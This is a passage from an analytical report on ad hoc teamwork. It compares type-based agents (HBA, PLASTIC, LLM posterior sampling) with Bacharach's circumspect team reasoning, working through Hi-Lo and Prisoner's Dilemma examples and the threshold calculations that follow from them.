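When types react to the agent's moves, looking ahead can change which move is best. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran HBA in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for being defected on. One of their types was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. An agent that considers only the current round always defects. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, whereas cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. HBA will therefore cooperate with such a partner even though it maximises only its own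 payoff.

However, HBA's planning ignores what the agent would learn about its partner's type as they interact. In the first line of the planning rule, the partner's imagined actions depend on g, so the agent accounts for how its own actions would influence the partner. But the type probabilities depend on the real history h, so they don't change during the imagined interaction.

A ten-round game of Hi-Lo shows how much an agent can lose this way. The partner always starts with low. With probability 0.4 he is a copier, who from then on repeats the agent's previous choice. Otherwise he is stubborn and always chooses low. If the agent chooses low throughout, it earns 10 for certain. It could instead choose high in the first two rounds, then settle on whichever option the partner chose in the second. That earns 18 with a copier and 8 with a stubborn partner, or 12 on average.

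HBA never tries choosing high. In every future it evaluates, it keeps the copier's probability at 0.4, even after the partner chooses high, which a stubborn partner would never do. Choosing high again therefore appears to be worth 0.8 a round, while low is worth 1, so the agent chooses low. The partner's next low fits both types, so the posterior doesn't change and the agent repeats the same calculation in the next round. With a copier, it ends up with 10 when it could have had 18.

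This example also undermines Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's claim that HBA plays optimally if the partner's type stays the same, is on the list, and always responds to a given history in the same way. The copier meets all three conditions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's argument relies on Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 theorem that a Bayesian player's predictions of the game eventually become correct if her beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. Here the agent expects low and sees low, so its predictions are correct from the start. But the theorem covers only the play that occurs, not how the partner would have answered a choice the agent never made.

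Albrecht and colleagues mention work on this problem that predates HBA. Carmel and Markovitch studied optimal exploration in repeated games, and Chalkiadakis and Boutilier built methods that estimate the value of the information an action brings. An agent can also update its beliefs within the futures it imagines, which would solve the copier game, but the computation grows quickly.

### Partners who change

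The posterior can adjust slowly, or not at all, if a partner changes type during the game. With the three types above, each low divides the odds of the first type against the second by 19, and each high multiplies them by 19. After fifty lows, it would take fifty highs to return those odds to their starting value. If a type gives some action zero probability, observing that action once rules out the type permanently, even if the partner adopts that type later.

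Albrecht and Ramamoorthy address this problem by adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and by giving recent actions more weight. In their foraging experiments, the latest action had a weight of 10, and actions more than ten steps back had no weight. No single action can eliminate a type, and the agent forgets old evidence quickly.

The drawback of addition is that evidence no longer accumulates. After one low, both versions give a posterior of 0.04, 0.63 and 0.33. After two lows, multiplication gives about 0.003, 0.78 and 0.22. Addition still gives 0.04, 0.63 and 0.33, and would after a hundred lows, because every type's total grows in the same proportion. The additive version suits a partner who switches often, but with a steady partner it leaves the agent much less sure than the evidence warrants.

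### The first experiments with HBA

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in level-based foraging, a game in which players move around a grid to collect food. Every player and every item of food has a level, and a group of players standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's. Each of those players receives a payoff equal to the item's level, and players receive a small penalty on any step when they don't collect food.

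They wrote four simple types. The first heads for the nearest food it can see, and the second for the food nearest the centre of the visible players. The third heads for the nearest food it can collect alone. The fourth considers the food it could collect with the other players' help and chooses whichever is closest to all the players.

In the hardest test, three players had to collect eight items on a ten-by-ten grid. HBA controlled one player, and its list contained the four types, all with unlimited sight. Its partners either followed the same four rules with limited sight or ran learning algorithms, so none exactly matched a type on the list. Each partner also had a 20 per cent chance of being "defective" and switching its behaviour at random every ten to thirty steps. For comparison, three learning algorithms without a list of types played the same thousand games.

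HBA finished 83 per cent of the games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the other algorithms. In finished games, HBA's payoff per step was more than twice that of the other algorithms when it used the ordinary posterior, and more than three times when it used the additive one. In a simpler test with a partner who changed type every ten to twenty steps, the additive version did as well as an agent that always knew the partner's current type.

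These are good results for a short list of rough guesses, but the guesses were fairly close. Four of the six kinds of partner followed the listed rules but could not see as far, and the learning partners often ended up behaving like two of the listed types. Six people also played all thousand games each and finished every one. The best of them earned more per step than a version of HBA that knew its partners' true types. Their advantage must have come at least partly from something other than knowledge of the partners, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute it partly to better planning.

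They also tried HBA on the public, at the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition in 2012. The 427 participants had an average age of about 17; 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors. Without knowing which opponent was which, each participant played one match of twenty rounds against HBA and another against a learning algorithm that estimated how often the person took each action.

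In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA's payoff did not differ significantly from the learning algorithm's. But in over 28 per cent of HBA's matches, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm. The two players' combined payoff was also significantly higher with HBA. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won 53.7 per cent of the time and the learning algorithm 44.0 per cent, but their average payoffs again did not differ significantly.

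Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the first result to planning. If the person behaves roughly like tit-for-tat, an agent that looks ten rounds ahead finds that cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting. All five types on HBA's list for the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate at least some of the time with a cooperative player, so the list itself favoured cooperation.

For rock-paper-scissors, they credit how quickly HBA recognised changes in behaviour. By their count, people went through 8.25 types in a match, keeping each for about two and a half rounds. That count comes from HBA's posterior, so it measures how often HBA's best guess of a person's type changed. A person who followed one complicated rule that wasn't on HBA's list of types would have appeared to change just as often.

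### PLASTIC: types from earlier partners

HBA needs someone to write its types, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy admit is cumbersome in complicated settings. An alternative is to learn the types from partners the agent has already worked with. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld, Kraus and Stone, 2017) does this with an algorithm called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), which has two versions.

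In PLASTIC-Model, the agent learns a model of each earlier team from records of that team's play. The model predicts what a teammate will do in a given state, so it serves as a type. With a new team, the agent keeps a probability for each model and plans by simulating many futures. For each simulation, it draws a model according to those probabilities.

PLASTIC-Policy is for settings such as robot soccer, which have too many states for this kind of planning. The agent learns a policy for each earlier team in advance, by trial and error. When it meets a new team, it only has to work out which earlier team the new one most resembles and follow the policy it learned for that team.

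The policy for the most likely partner type can fail to choose the best action. In the earlier Hi-Lo example, the partner has a 60 per cent chance of being a type that always chooses low, and otherwise always chooses high. PLASTIC-Policy would choose low and earn 0.6 on average, less than the 0.68 from blending policies or the 0.8 from always choosing high. It gives up some expected payoff to avoid planning, and the loss shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of its partner's type.

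PLASTIC also updates its beliefs differently from HBA. After each action, the agent computes a loss for every model, equal to one minus the probability the model gave to that action. It multiplies each model's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the constant η (eta) is at most one half, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Bayes' rule would instead multiply each weight by the probability itself.

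This makes PLASTIC more cautious. Suppose η is one half in the Hi-Lo example with three types. When the partner chooses low, the losses are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, so the agent multiplies the weights by 0.525, 0.975 and 0.75. The new weights are 0.29, 0.40 and 0.31, whereas Bayes' rule gave 0.04, 0.63 and 0.33. The probability that the partner chooses high next is still 0.45, so an agent that maximises its expected payoff stays with high. It switches to low only after three lows in a row, when the probability drops to 0.29.

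Caution is sensible when the models are only approximate. A model learned from other teams will sometimes give a very low probability to something the new team does, and under Bayes' rule one such surprise can leave an otherwise good model with almost no weight. With η at one half, PLASTIC never cuts a model's weight by more than half at a step, before rescaling. But if the types are exactly right, the caution makes the agent learn more slowly than the evidence allows. In Hi-Lo, an agent that tries for high for two extra rounds with a partner who nearly always chooses low loses almost 2 in expected payoff. Unlike HBA's additive rule, PLASTIC's update accumulates evidence, so with a steady partner the agent eventually becomes nearly certain of the partner's type.

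Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC on two tasks. In the *pursuit domain*, the agent replaces one member of a team of predators that has to trap a prey on a grid. They tested it with more than forty teams it had not met before. In the other task, soccer played by programs in the RoboCup simulation league, they used seven unfamiliar teams. Independent developers had written the teammates, and Barrett and colleagues did nothing to make the new teams resemble the old ones. They found that PLASTIC could still identify and use similarities between the old and new teams, and that it adapted quickly.

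This was a harder test of the type-based idea than Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging game, because the people who wrote the partners had not built the agent. But all the developers were writing teammates for the same task, and competent solutions to one task have a lot in common. An agent can't count on that similarity in a game like Hi-Lo, where two equally competent groups may have settled on different conventions.

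### Learned models and language models

Later researchers kept the structure and replaced its parts with neural networks. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, survey systems in which one network models the behaviour of each type of teammate and another detects when a teammate changes type. They object that such systems need a lot of data and computation and are hard to inspect or revise.

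Their own system predicts each teammate's next action with small decision trees, the first of which they built from only 1,000 recorded examples. The agent keeps using a model while its predictions match what the teammate does, and revises it if they repeatedly fail. They tested the system in a simulated household, where up to three ad hoc agents helped with jobs such as making breakfast.

The system uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, only to guess which household task will come next, not to infer what kind of partner the agent has. Guessing the next task lets the agent fetch ingredients for lunch while it is at the fridge for breakfast. Dodampegama and Sridharan cite evidence that language models make arbitrary decisions in unfamiliar situations, and they have the agent check each guess against its knowledge of the household.

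The agents in Kang (2026), *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, play repeated games. Each agent has a menu of strategies that its opponent might be following, with a short description of each. In every round, the agent gives a language model the rules, the history and the menu, and asks it to judge how well each strategy fits, turn the judgements into probabilities, and draw one strategy using those probabilities. An ordinary program then simulates each of the agent's own candidate strategies against the one drawn, and the agent plays the next move of whichever earns the most.

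This method is *posterior sampling*. HBA averages over all types, whereas Kang's agent draws one type and responds as if that type were certain. He chose sampling because studies have found that language models don't reliably pick the option with the highest expected payoff, even when that payoff is calculated from the probabilities the models report. He argues that their choices look more like random draws from their beliefs.

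Sampling lowers the expected payoff in a single round. After observing one low in the three-type Hi-Lo example, the agent draws the type that favours low with probability 0.63 and responds with low. Otherwise it draws one of the other two types, and the best response to either is high. Its expected payoff is about 0.66, compared with 0.76 for HBA. Kang proves that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, this loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. Here that probability is about 0.5, while the actual loss, rescaled to the same range, is about 0.05. The bound is therefore loose, but it implies that the loss disappears as the agent becomes certain.

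In the copier game, sampling can gain more than it loses, because it can lead the agent to try high, which HBA never does. Each round the agent draws the copier with probability 0.4, and when it does, it chooses high, the best response to a copier with several rounds to go. The partner's next move then reveals his type. The chance that the agent hasn't tried high by the end of the fifth round is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent.

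Kang's main theorem is that if every player's menu contains the opponents' true strategies, and the players eventually believe in those strategies or in others that would give them the same payoffs, then their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of repeated games. This is a weak guarantee for Hi-Lo, because both players choosing low in every round is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Two agents could meet the theorem's conditions and still earn half of what they could have earned.

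Kang's experiments cover five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a pricing game about promotions. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for at least 200 rounds, and he ran every condition twenty times. He compared posterior sampling with two baselines. In one, the model named its next action with its reasoning mode off. In the other, which follows earlier work by Elif Akata and colleagues, it first predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. He scored the moves in rounds 190 to 200 on whether they fitted any equilibrium he identified and, separately, on whether they followed one particular cooperative plan. He also ran versions in which the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations. The table gives the range over the five games.

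| Measure | Names an action | Predicts, then acts | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative plan, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative plan, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

In the first row, the model that just named an action scored 100 per cent in four of the five games and failed in the other, which is about a seller who can pass off poor goods as good ones.

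The gap on the cooperative plan is very large, but Kang had written the plan into the prompt. For each game, the prompt described one cooperative strategy for each player and encouraged the agent to expect the opponent to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, defect for three rounds after being exploited, and then forgive. All three methods received this information, so the comparison is fair, and the result is evidence that looking ahead matters. The baselines still chose the immediate payoff, while the planning program found that cooperation earned more in the long run. Kang describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs.

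Kang's experiment provides very little evidence about whether a language model can recognise a stranger's type. The opponent was another copy of the same model with a corresponding prompt, so an agent that ignored the history and always assumed the strategy in the prompt might well have scored just as highly. The high scores also depend on the planning program, which the baselines lacked. To test recognition, Kang would have had to pair his agents with partners who followed a different strategy from the menu, or none of the strategies on it, while the prompt still recommended the cooperative one.

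## Whether circumspect team reasoning is a case of type-based choice

Ann's doubt about Bob fits easily into the form that HBA uses. Her list has two types of partner, team reasoners and everyone else, with prior probabilities ω and 1 − ω, and she takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If circumspect team reasoning is nothing more than this, anyone who has built a type-based agent can turn it into a circumspect team reasoner by editing its list of types. The argument for this has three premises:

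1. Both methods assign probabilities to the kinds of partner an agent may have met.
2. Both attach to each kind a rule for what such a partner does.
3. Both choose whatever has the highest expected payoff for the pair.

If all three are true, circumspect team reasoning is type-based choice with two types.

Premise 1 is true. Bacharach's ω concerns how a partner reasons, and a type in HBA is a program, but this difference doesn't matter as long as the partner's way of reasoning determines what he does.

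Premise 3 is true in Hi-Lo, where Ann's payoff, Bob's payoff and U are the same number. It is false in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because HBA maximises the agent's own payoff and therefore defects, whatever it believes about its partner. A designer can remove this difference by telling the agent to maximise U, and I will assume the designer has done this.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. If a partner doesn't team reason, Ann takes their rule as given, for example that old programs always choose low. If a partner does team reason, their rule is to carry out their part of the best protocol, and Ann is still working out which protocol is best. When she compares "both aim for high" with "both aim for low", she varies both her own action and that of a team-reasoning Bob. An HBA agent varies only its own action and takes the probabilities π(b | h, θ) in its planning rule as inputs.

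Suppose ω is 0.9, partners who don't team reason always choose low, and Ann's list describes team reasoners as choosing low too. As a type-based agent, she expects 1 from low and 0 from high, so she chooses low. As a circumspect team reasoner, she chooses high, because aiming for high is worth 2 × 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.63 to the pair and aiming for low is worth 1.

### A player's type as the team she acts for

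Theorists of team reasoning have compared it with games that have types. Bacharach (1999) described players who act sometimes as individuals and sometimes as members of a team, with chance determining which team a player reasons for. A player who reasons as an individual is a team of one. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, set out this framework, called *unreliable team interaction*, and compared it with Bayesian games, Harsanyi's games with types. HBA also takes its types from Harsanyi, so their result is relevant to the identity argument, but extending it from Bayesian games to ad hoc teamwork is an inference that neither literature has made.

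An unreliable team interaction consists of:

- the players, each with a set of actions;
- a set M of teams, where a team is any group of one or more players;
- for each team k in M, a payoff function vₖ, which gives a number for every combination of actions;
- a prior Ω, which gives the probability of each way of assigning the players to teams.

A player's type is the team she acts for. In Ann and Bob's game the teams are {Ann}, {Bob} and {Ann, Bob}, so Ann's type is either {Ann} or {Ann, Bob}. If each independently acts for the pair with probability ω, then Ω gives probability ω² to both doing so. Ω can also describe correlated types, such as those of two people from the same town who tend to see a game in the same way. It can describe larger groups too. If Carol joins, Ann might act for herself, for herself and Bob, or for all three, so a single probability no longer describes her type.

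A protocol for team k assigns an action to each member of k, and anyone who is acting for k does her part. Write α for a complete set of protocols, one for every team. The value of α to team k is

EVₖ(α) = Σ_t Ω(t) × vₖ(α₁(t₁), …, αₙ(tₙ))

Here t is an assignment of players to teams, tᵢ is the team that player i acts for under t, and αᵢ(tᵢ) is her action under that team's protocol. The sum runs over all assignments. In Hi-Lo, if the one-member teams choose low and the protocol for {Ann, Bob} is for both to choose high, the formula gives 2ω² + (1 − ω)², which a circumspect team reasoner compares with 1.

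The set α is an equilibrium if no team could raise its expected value by changing its protocol while the other teams keep theirs. Pacuit and Roy also let the players receive signals about the world before they act, but leave signals out of their proof.

### Every team equilibrium is a Bayesian equilibrium

Each unreliable team interaction has a matching Bayesian game with the same players, actions, types and prior. Each player chooses an action for each of her possible types, and her payoff is vₖ if her type is k. Pacuit and Roy call a player of type k a benefactor of k. She wants what the team wants but decides alone. The players are in a *Bayesian equilibrium* if no player could raise her expected payoff by changing her action for any of her types, given what the others do.

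This is close to the position of a type-based agent whose payoff is U, which also takes the behaviour of each type as given.

Pacuit and Roy prove that every equilibrium of the team interaction is also a Bayesian equilibrium of the matching game. Suppose one were not. Then some player acting for some team k, say Ann, could raise the expected value of vₖ by switching from her assigned action to another while everyone else acted as before. But team k could have chosen a protocol that gave Ann this other action and was otherwise the same. The new protocol would change the outcome only when Ann acts for k, and in those cases it would be better for k on average. So EVₖ would be higher, and the original protocols would not have been an equilibrium.

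The proof works because a team can make every change that one of its members could make. It can also make changes that no member could make alone, which is why the converse fails. In Hi-Lo, suppose that people outside T always choose low, and that both Ann and Bob would choose low even when acting for the pair. Ann can't do better by switching to high, which would give her nothing because Bob will choose low whatever his type. The same is true of Bob. Both choosing low is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium at every value of ω, including ω = 1, when both players are certain to care only about the pair. But when ω is above two thirds, the team could do better by moving both players to high at once.

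For players acting for the pair, and ignoring equilibria in which they choose at random, the possibilities are:

| ω | Bayesian equilibria | Best protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Both low | Both low |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Both low, or both high | Both low |
| Above 2/3 | Both low, or both high | Both high |

Benefactors can therefore go wrong in two ways. When ω is 0.9, they may both settle on low, even though aiming for high is worth more. When ω is 0.5, they may both settle on high, which is worth 0.75 to the pair, even though low is worth 1. In each case their beliefs about each other are correct and neither gains by switching alone.

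Pacuit and Roy try to illustrate the failure of the converse with a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their example doesn't work. Their team payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one player cooperates alone and 1 for mutual defection, and they conclude that team reasoners should cooperate only if ω is at least one third. But a lone cooperator raises the team payoff in that game, and the protocol for both to cooperate is worth 1 + 2ω, which beats mutual defection at every positive ω. A Prisoner's Dilemma with team payoffs of 8, 5 and 6, in the same order, does illustrate the point, because mutual cooperation by benefactors is a Bayesian equilibrium once ω reaches one quarter but is the best protocol only above one half.

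If the partners who don't team reason choose at random, benefactors can be stuck on low only if there are enough of them. Suppose that Ann and Bob would both choose low when acting for the pair. Ann then expects Bob to choose high with probability (1 − ω)/2, and high is her best response if this probability is above one third. When ω is 0.2, the probability is 0.4, so she switches to high and low is no longer an equilibrium. When ω is 0.5, it is 0.25, so she stays with low. Circumspect team reasoners would choose high at every positive ω.

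### Outsiders who respond

Bacharach's circumspect theory gives outsiders fixed *default choices*. Always choosing low is a plausible default for an old program but an odd one for a person who wants a high payoff. In *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, Hofmeyr and Ross (2019) use the term "strategic remainder problem" for cases where outsiders have strategic aims of their own, and refer readers to Bacharach's 1999 paper for it.

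In an unreliable team interaction, outsiders are teams of one, and their choices must be best responses too. This changes the results for Hi-Lo. When the team aims for high, an outsider will choose low only if ω is at most one third, since otherwise her partner is likely enough to choose high that she would prefer high too. But the team will aim for high against outsiders who choose low only if ω is at least two thirds. No value of ω satisfies both conditions, so it is never an equilibrium for the team to aim for high while outsiders choose low.

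In Hi-Lo, everyone choosing high is an equilibrium of the team interaction at every ω. Everyone choosing low is also an equilibrium as long as ω is no more than two thirds, because up to that point the team does no better by aiming for high when outsiders choose low. So when outsiders adapt to what others do, team reasoning rules out the low outcome only if team reasoners are common enough. With ω at one half, two otherwise similar groups could settle on different options, and neither group's team would have a reason to change.

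### Sharing the group's goal

Philosophers have debated the same difference in terms of intentions. Raimo Tuomela distinguished the "we-mode", in which people think and act as a group, from the "I-mode", in which each person thinks as an individual. Someone in the I-mode may still want what is best for the group, which Tuomela called the pro-group I-mode. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) argued that Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's view that we-mode reasoning can't be reduced to I-mode reasoning.

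The theorem gives them good grounds if we take the benefactor to be the individual in the pro-group I-mode. Like the perfectly selfless Ann in Gold and Colman's argument, the benefactor has no reason to reject low in Hi-Lo if she expects her partner to choose it.

Sharing the goal is sometimes enough to make a player cooperate. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson, 2017) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The pair's total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 4 when neither does. Someone who cares about the total will therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, and she needs neither team reasoning nor any belief about her partner. Sharing the goal turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a form of Hi-Lo only when a lone cooperator lowers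 the total, as in the game with payoffs of 8, 5 and 6.

Petersson agrees that team reasoning differs from benefiting the team, but doubts that Tuomela's theory captures the difference. On Tuomela's definition, a person has a we-mode intention if, roughly, she intends to do her part in a joint action, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they all believe this of one another. Two people who both choose low can satisfy this definition, since each intends to do her part in "both choose low" and correctly expects the other to do the same. Petersson concludes that the definition lacks the change of viewpoint that Bacharach insisted on, in which a player asks what *we* should do. He adds that low may even look safer to someone who is unsure that the others care about the group.

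Miller (2023) raises a more basic doubt in *Joint actions*, questioning whether the we-mode and the pro-group I-mode can be satisfactorily told apart. Perhaps they can't as descriptions of states of mind, but a benefactor and a team reasoner still differ in what they compare. The benefactor compares her own actions while holding the partner's behaviour fixed, and the team reasoner compares combinations of both partners' actions. A computer program can make either comparison, whether or not it has a "we" perspective.

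Hakli and colleagues also argue that Bacharach's theory and standard game theory both neglect the stage at which people share information before they decide. The criticism is fair when people can talk, because Ann can then ask Bob how he sees the game, and his answer may bring ω close to 1 or 0. The problem of strangers is hard partly because they lack this stage.

### Three thresholds for the same game

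The methods differ in the value of ω at which each switches from low to high. The thresholds below were calculated for this report, not taken from published work, using the payoffs of the 2/1 game and assuming that partners who don't team reason always choose low.

A best responder who expects team reasoners to choose high will choose high herself only if ω is above one third. If Bob team reasons, she gets 2 from choosing high and nothing from choosing low. If he doesn't, she gets nothing from high and 1 from low. High therefore has the greater expected payoff when 2ω is greater than 1 − ω.

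If Ann is sure that she team reasons, and she chooses for all team reasoners, aiming for high again loses 1 if Bob doesn't team reason. If he does, it gains only 1, because the alternative is now that both of them choose low and get 1 each. High is therefore better if ω is greater than 1 − ω, that is, if ω is above one half. This is the interim comparison, which uses Ann's knowledge that she is in T.

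On Bacharach's ex ante count, aiming for high is better only if ω is above two thirds, as before. This count also includes the cases in which Ann is outside T, where aiming for high loses 1 if Bob is in T and makes no difference if he isn't.

| ω | Best response: high, low | Interim: high, low | Ex ante: high, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 1 | 0.72, 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 1 | 0.68, 1 |
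| 0.6 | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.2, 1 | 0.88, 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6, 0.2 | 1.6, 1 | 1.32, 1 |

At an ω of 0.4 only the best responder chooses high. At 0.6 the interim reasoner does too, and at 0.8 all three do.

The gap between one third and one half arises because the two reasoners expect different payoffs from low. A best responder assumes that a team-reasoning Bob will choose high whatever she does, so she expects low to match only the partners who don't team reason. An interim team reasoner assumes that a team-reasoning Bob will choose low if low is the better plan. She therefore expects 1 from low, and chooses high only if she expects more than 1 from it.

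The gap between one half and two thirds comes from the case in which only Bob is in T. Ann knows that this case is not the actual one, since she is team reasoning, but the ex ante count still includes it. Bacharach's description of team reasoning as "do-it-yourself direction", which Hofmeyr and Ross quote, helps to explain why. A director works out the best combination of actions and tells each player her part, and a team reasoner does this work for herself. In the circumspect version, we can imagine that each player receives the director's message with probability ω. The director writes the messages before he knows who will get them, so he must allow for the possibility that only Bob's arrives.

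Ann could object that she already has her message. Knowing only that somebody received one would not change the comparison, because it rules out only the case in which the protocol makes no difference. But knowing that Ann received one removes one of the two cases in which the players fail to match, which halves the weight of the loss. If the players' ways of reasoning are perfectly correlated, neither is ever alone in T and the gap disappears.

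For payoffs of a for high and b for low, the thresholds are b/(a + b) for the best responder, b/a for the interim reasoner and 2b/(a + b) for the ex ante reasoner, so the best responder's threshold is always half the ex ante one. With payoffs of ten and nine, the thresholds are about 0.47, 0.90 and 0.95. With payoffs of ten and one, they are about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.18. When the two payoffs are nearly equal, whether Ann chooses for herself or for the team matters much more than whether she reasons ex ante or interim. When the payoff for high is far larger, the opposite is true.

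A type-based agent has a threshold of one third only because its list describes team reasoners as choosing high. If the list describes them as choosing low, the agent chooses low at every ω. If the list gives them probability s of choosing high, the agent chooses high only if ω × s is above one third. Its threshold therefore depends on an entry that a designer has to fill in, whereas a team reasoner's threshold follows from the payoffs and the behaviour of people outside T.

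### Which count suits a machine

A person may fail to see a game as a problem for "us", and ω allows for that failure. A machine built always to team reason can't fail in this way, so its probability of belonging to T is 1. Bacharach's schema is therefore wrong to give such a machine the same ω as the other players.

Suppose the machine meets people, a proportion ω of whom team reason while the rest always choose low. If we give each player the correct probability of being in T, the ex ante value of aiming for high is 2ω, because the machine is always in T and matches its partner whenever the partner is too. The threshold for ω drops to one half, and the machine's ex ante and interim values are the same.

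For the human partner, the interim and ex ante counts differ. If Bob is in T, he knows that both he and the machine are team reasoning, so on the interim count aiming for high is worth 2 and he should choose it at every ω. At an ω of 0.4, Bob would choose high and the machine would choose low, though each calculated correctly from what it knew. On the ex ante count, both should choose low. This is a strong reason for team reasoners to use the ex ante count, because a protocol coordinates people only if they all pick the same one, and interim values can differ between members. Pacuit and Roy listed interim rationality in these games as an open question.

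Even the ex ante count works only if Bob knows what the machine is. If he assigns it the same ω as a person, his threshold is two thirds. At an ω of 0.6, he chooses low, as do all the partners who don't team reason. A machine that uses the correct threshold of one half chooses high and gets nothing in every game. It would do better to choose low, so its partner's mistaken count matters more to it than its own correct one.

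The situation is different if the same designer supplies many machines to a pool that also contains old programs. For example, a hundred pairs might be drawn at random from a large pool of 60 per cent team-reasoning machines and 40 per cent old programs that always choose low.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Each gets, if the machines aim for high | Each gets, if the machines aim for low |
|---|---|---|---|
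| Two machines | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| One machine, one old program | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Two old programs | 16 | 1 | 1 |

If the machines aim for high, the average payoff across the pool is 0.88, and if they aim for low it is 1. But the machines' own average rises from 1 to 1.2 if they aim for high, because 72 of the 120 are paired with another machine and get 2 each, while the other 48 get nothing. The old programs' average falls from 1 to 0.4.

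The ex ante count averages over pairs and the interim count averages over machines, so the interim count includes each pair of two machines twice and each mixed pair once. A designer responsible for the whole pool should use the ex ante threshold of two thirds, while one who wants her own machines to score well should use one half. The test that Stone and colleagues proposed for ad hoc agents rewards using one half, since the candidate takes part in every game that the evaluator scores. Team reasoners in Bacharach's sense care about everyone in S, including people outside T, so the loss to the old programs matters to them and the ex ante threshold fits their aim.

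### Putting a team reasoner on the list

The identity argument failed because "team reasoner" had no rule of behaviour until somebody chose a protocol. The designer could repair the argument by defining a type that does its part in the best protocol, calculating that protocol for the given ω, and adding the result to the agent's list.

The theorem guarantees that the repaired agent chooses as circumspect team reasoning recommends, provided that there is a single best protocol. If the others follow that protocol, no member can do better for the team by switching alone, so doing one's own part is always a best response. In the 2/1 game, with outsiders who always choose low, the best protocol at an ω of 0.7 is high. The new type therefore chooses high, and the agent expects 1.4 from high and 0.3 from low. At an ω of 0.6, the best protocol is low, and every partner on the list chooses low, so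 the agent does too.

However, the agent's expected-payoff calculation doesn't determine the choice between high and low. The designer made that choice when she worked out the best protocol, and working out the best protocol is the whole of circumspect team reasoning. If she had mistakenly written "low" at an ω of 0.9, the agent would still have chosen low. A best-response calculation can confirm that Ann should go along with a plan, but it can't establish whether the plan is good.

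The new type also breaks a rule of the type-based method. In HBA, a type's program does not depend on the probability assigned to it, but the new type's program does. If the designer raises ω from 0.6 to 0.7, the type switches from always choosing low to always choosing high. At 0.6 its program is the same as the old programs, so the list in effect contains only one type.

This dependence is awkward but not viciously circular, because the designer can take ω as a number and calculate the protocol from it. It becomes vicious if she tries to avoid that calculation by defining a team reasoner as a partner who cares about the pair and responds as well as possible to the agent. The type's behaviour then depends on the agent's choice, which in turn depends on the type's behaviour. Both choosing high satisfies this definition, and so does both choosing low, so Ann faces the same regress that defeated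 best-response reasoning.

A more modest repair fits the type-based method. Different people may use different values of ω, so the agent can list the behaviours that would result, such as "always high" and "always low", and give each a probability. It then needs no opinion about how its partner reasons, and chooses high if the probability of high is above one third. Such an agent can predict team reasoners and respond to them as well as its probabilities allow, but it doesn't become a team reasoner itself. If two of these agents meet and each starts by giving "always high" a probability of 0.3, each expects 0.6 from high and 0.7 from low, so both choose low. Each then becomes sure that the other always chooses low, and they get 1 a round for as long as they play, whereas two circumspect team reasoners with an ω of 0.9 would get 2.

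Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, makes a related argument against the claim that team reasoning transcends ordinary decision theory, namely that team reasoning gives the same recommendations as a certain type of I-mode intention directed at what "we" do. This is compatible with the theorem, because an individual whose intention already includes the right joint plan will act as a team reasoner would, just as an agent with the right protocol on its list does. How the intention came to include that plan still needs explaining.

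The identity argument does succeed if we treat the team as the one choosing. Pacuit and Roy show that an unreliable team interaction is equivalent to an ordinary game in which the players are the teams, their actions are protocols, and their payoffs are the expected values EVₖ. An equilibrium of the team interaction is a Nash equilibrium of this game. When people outside T have fixed default choices, the team {Ann, Bob} is an agent that takes their behaviour as given and picks the protocol with the highest expected payoff. Its members carry out that protocol unreliably. At this level, premise 2 is true, because the team needs a rule only for the behaviour of people it doesn't control.

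Ann alone can't be that agent. She controls one member's action, and can treat the team's choice as hers to make only if a team-reasoning Bob would reach the same result from the same numbers. The designer of an ad hoc agent is in the same position, since she writes one program and can't change its partners. If the partners are copies of her agent, she does choose for the whole team, and can use circumspect team reasoning to decide what to write. If strangers built them, it helps only to the extent that those strangers reason the same way and agree on ω.

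## How an agent can tell whether its partner team reasons

Strangers who use circumspect team reasoning have to agree on ω, so each needs a way to estimate it. A player might judge it from the game's payoffs, from what she knows about people like her partner, or from what her partner does. None of these methods is easy, partly because team reasoners and other people often make the same choices.

### Estimating ω before play

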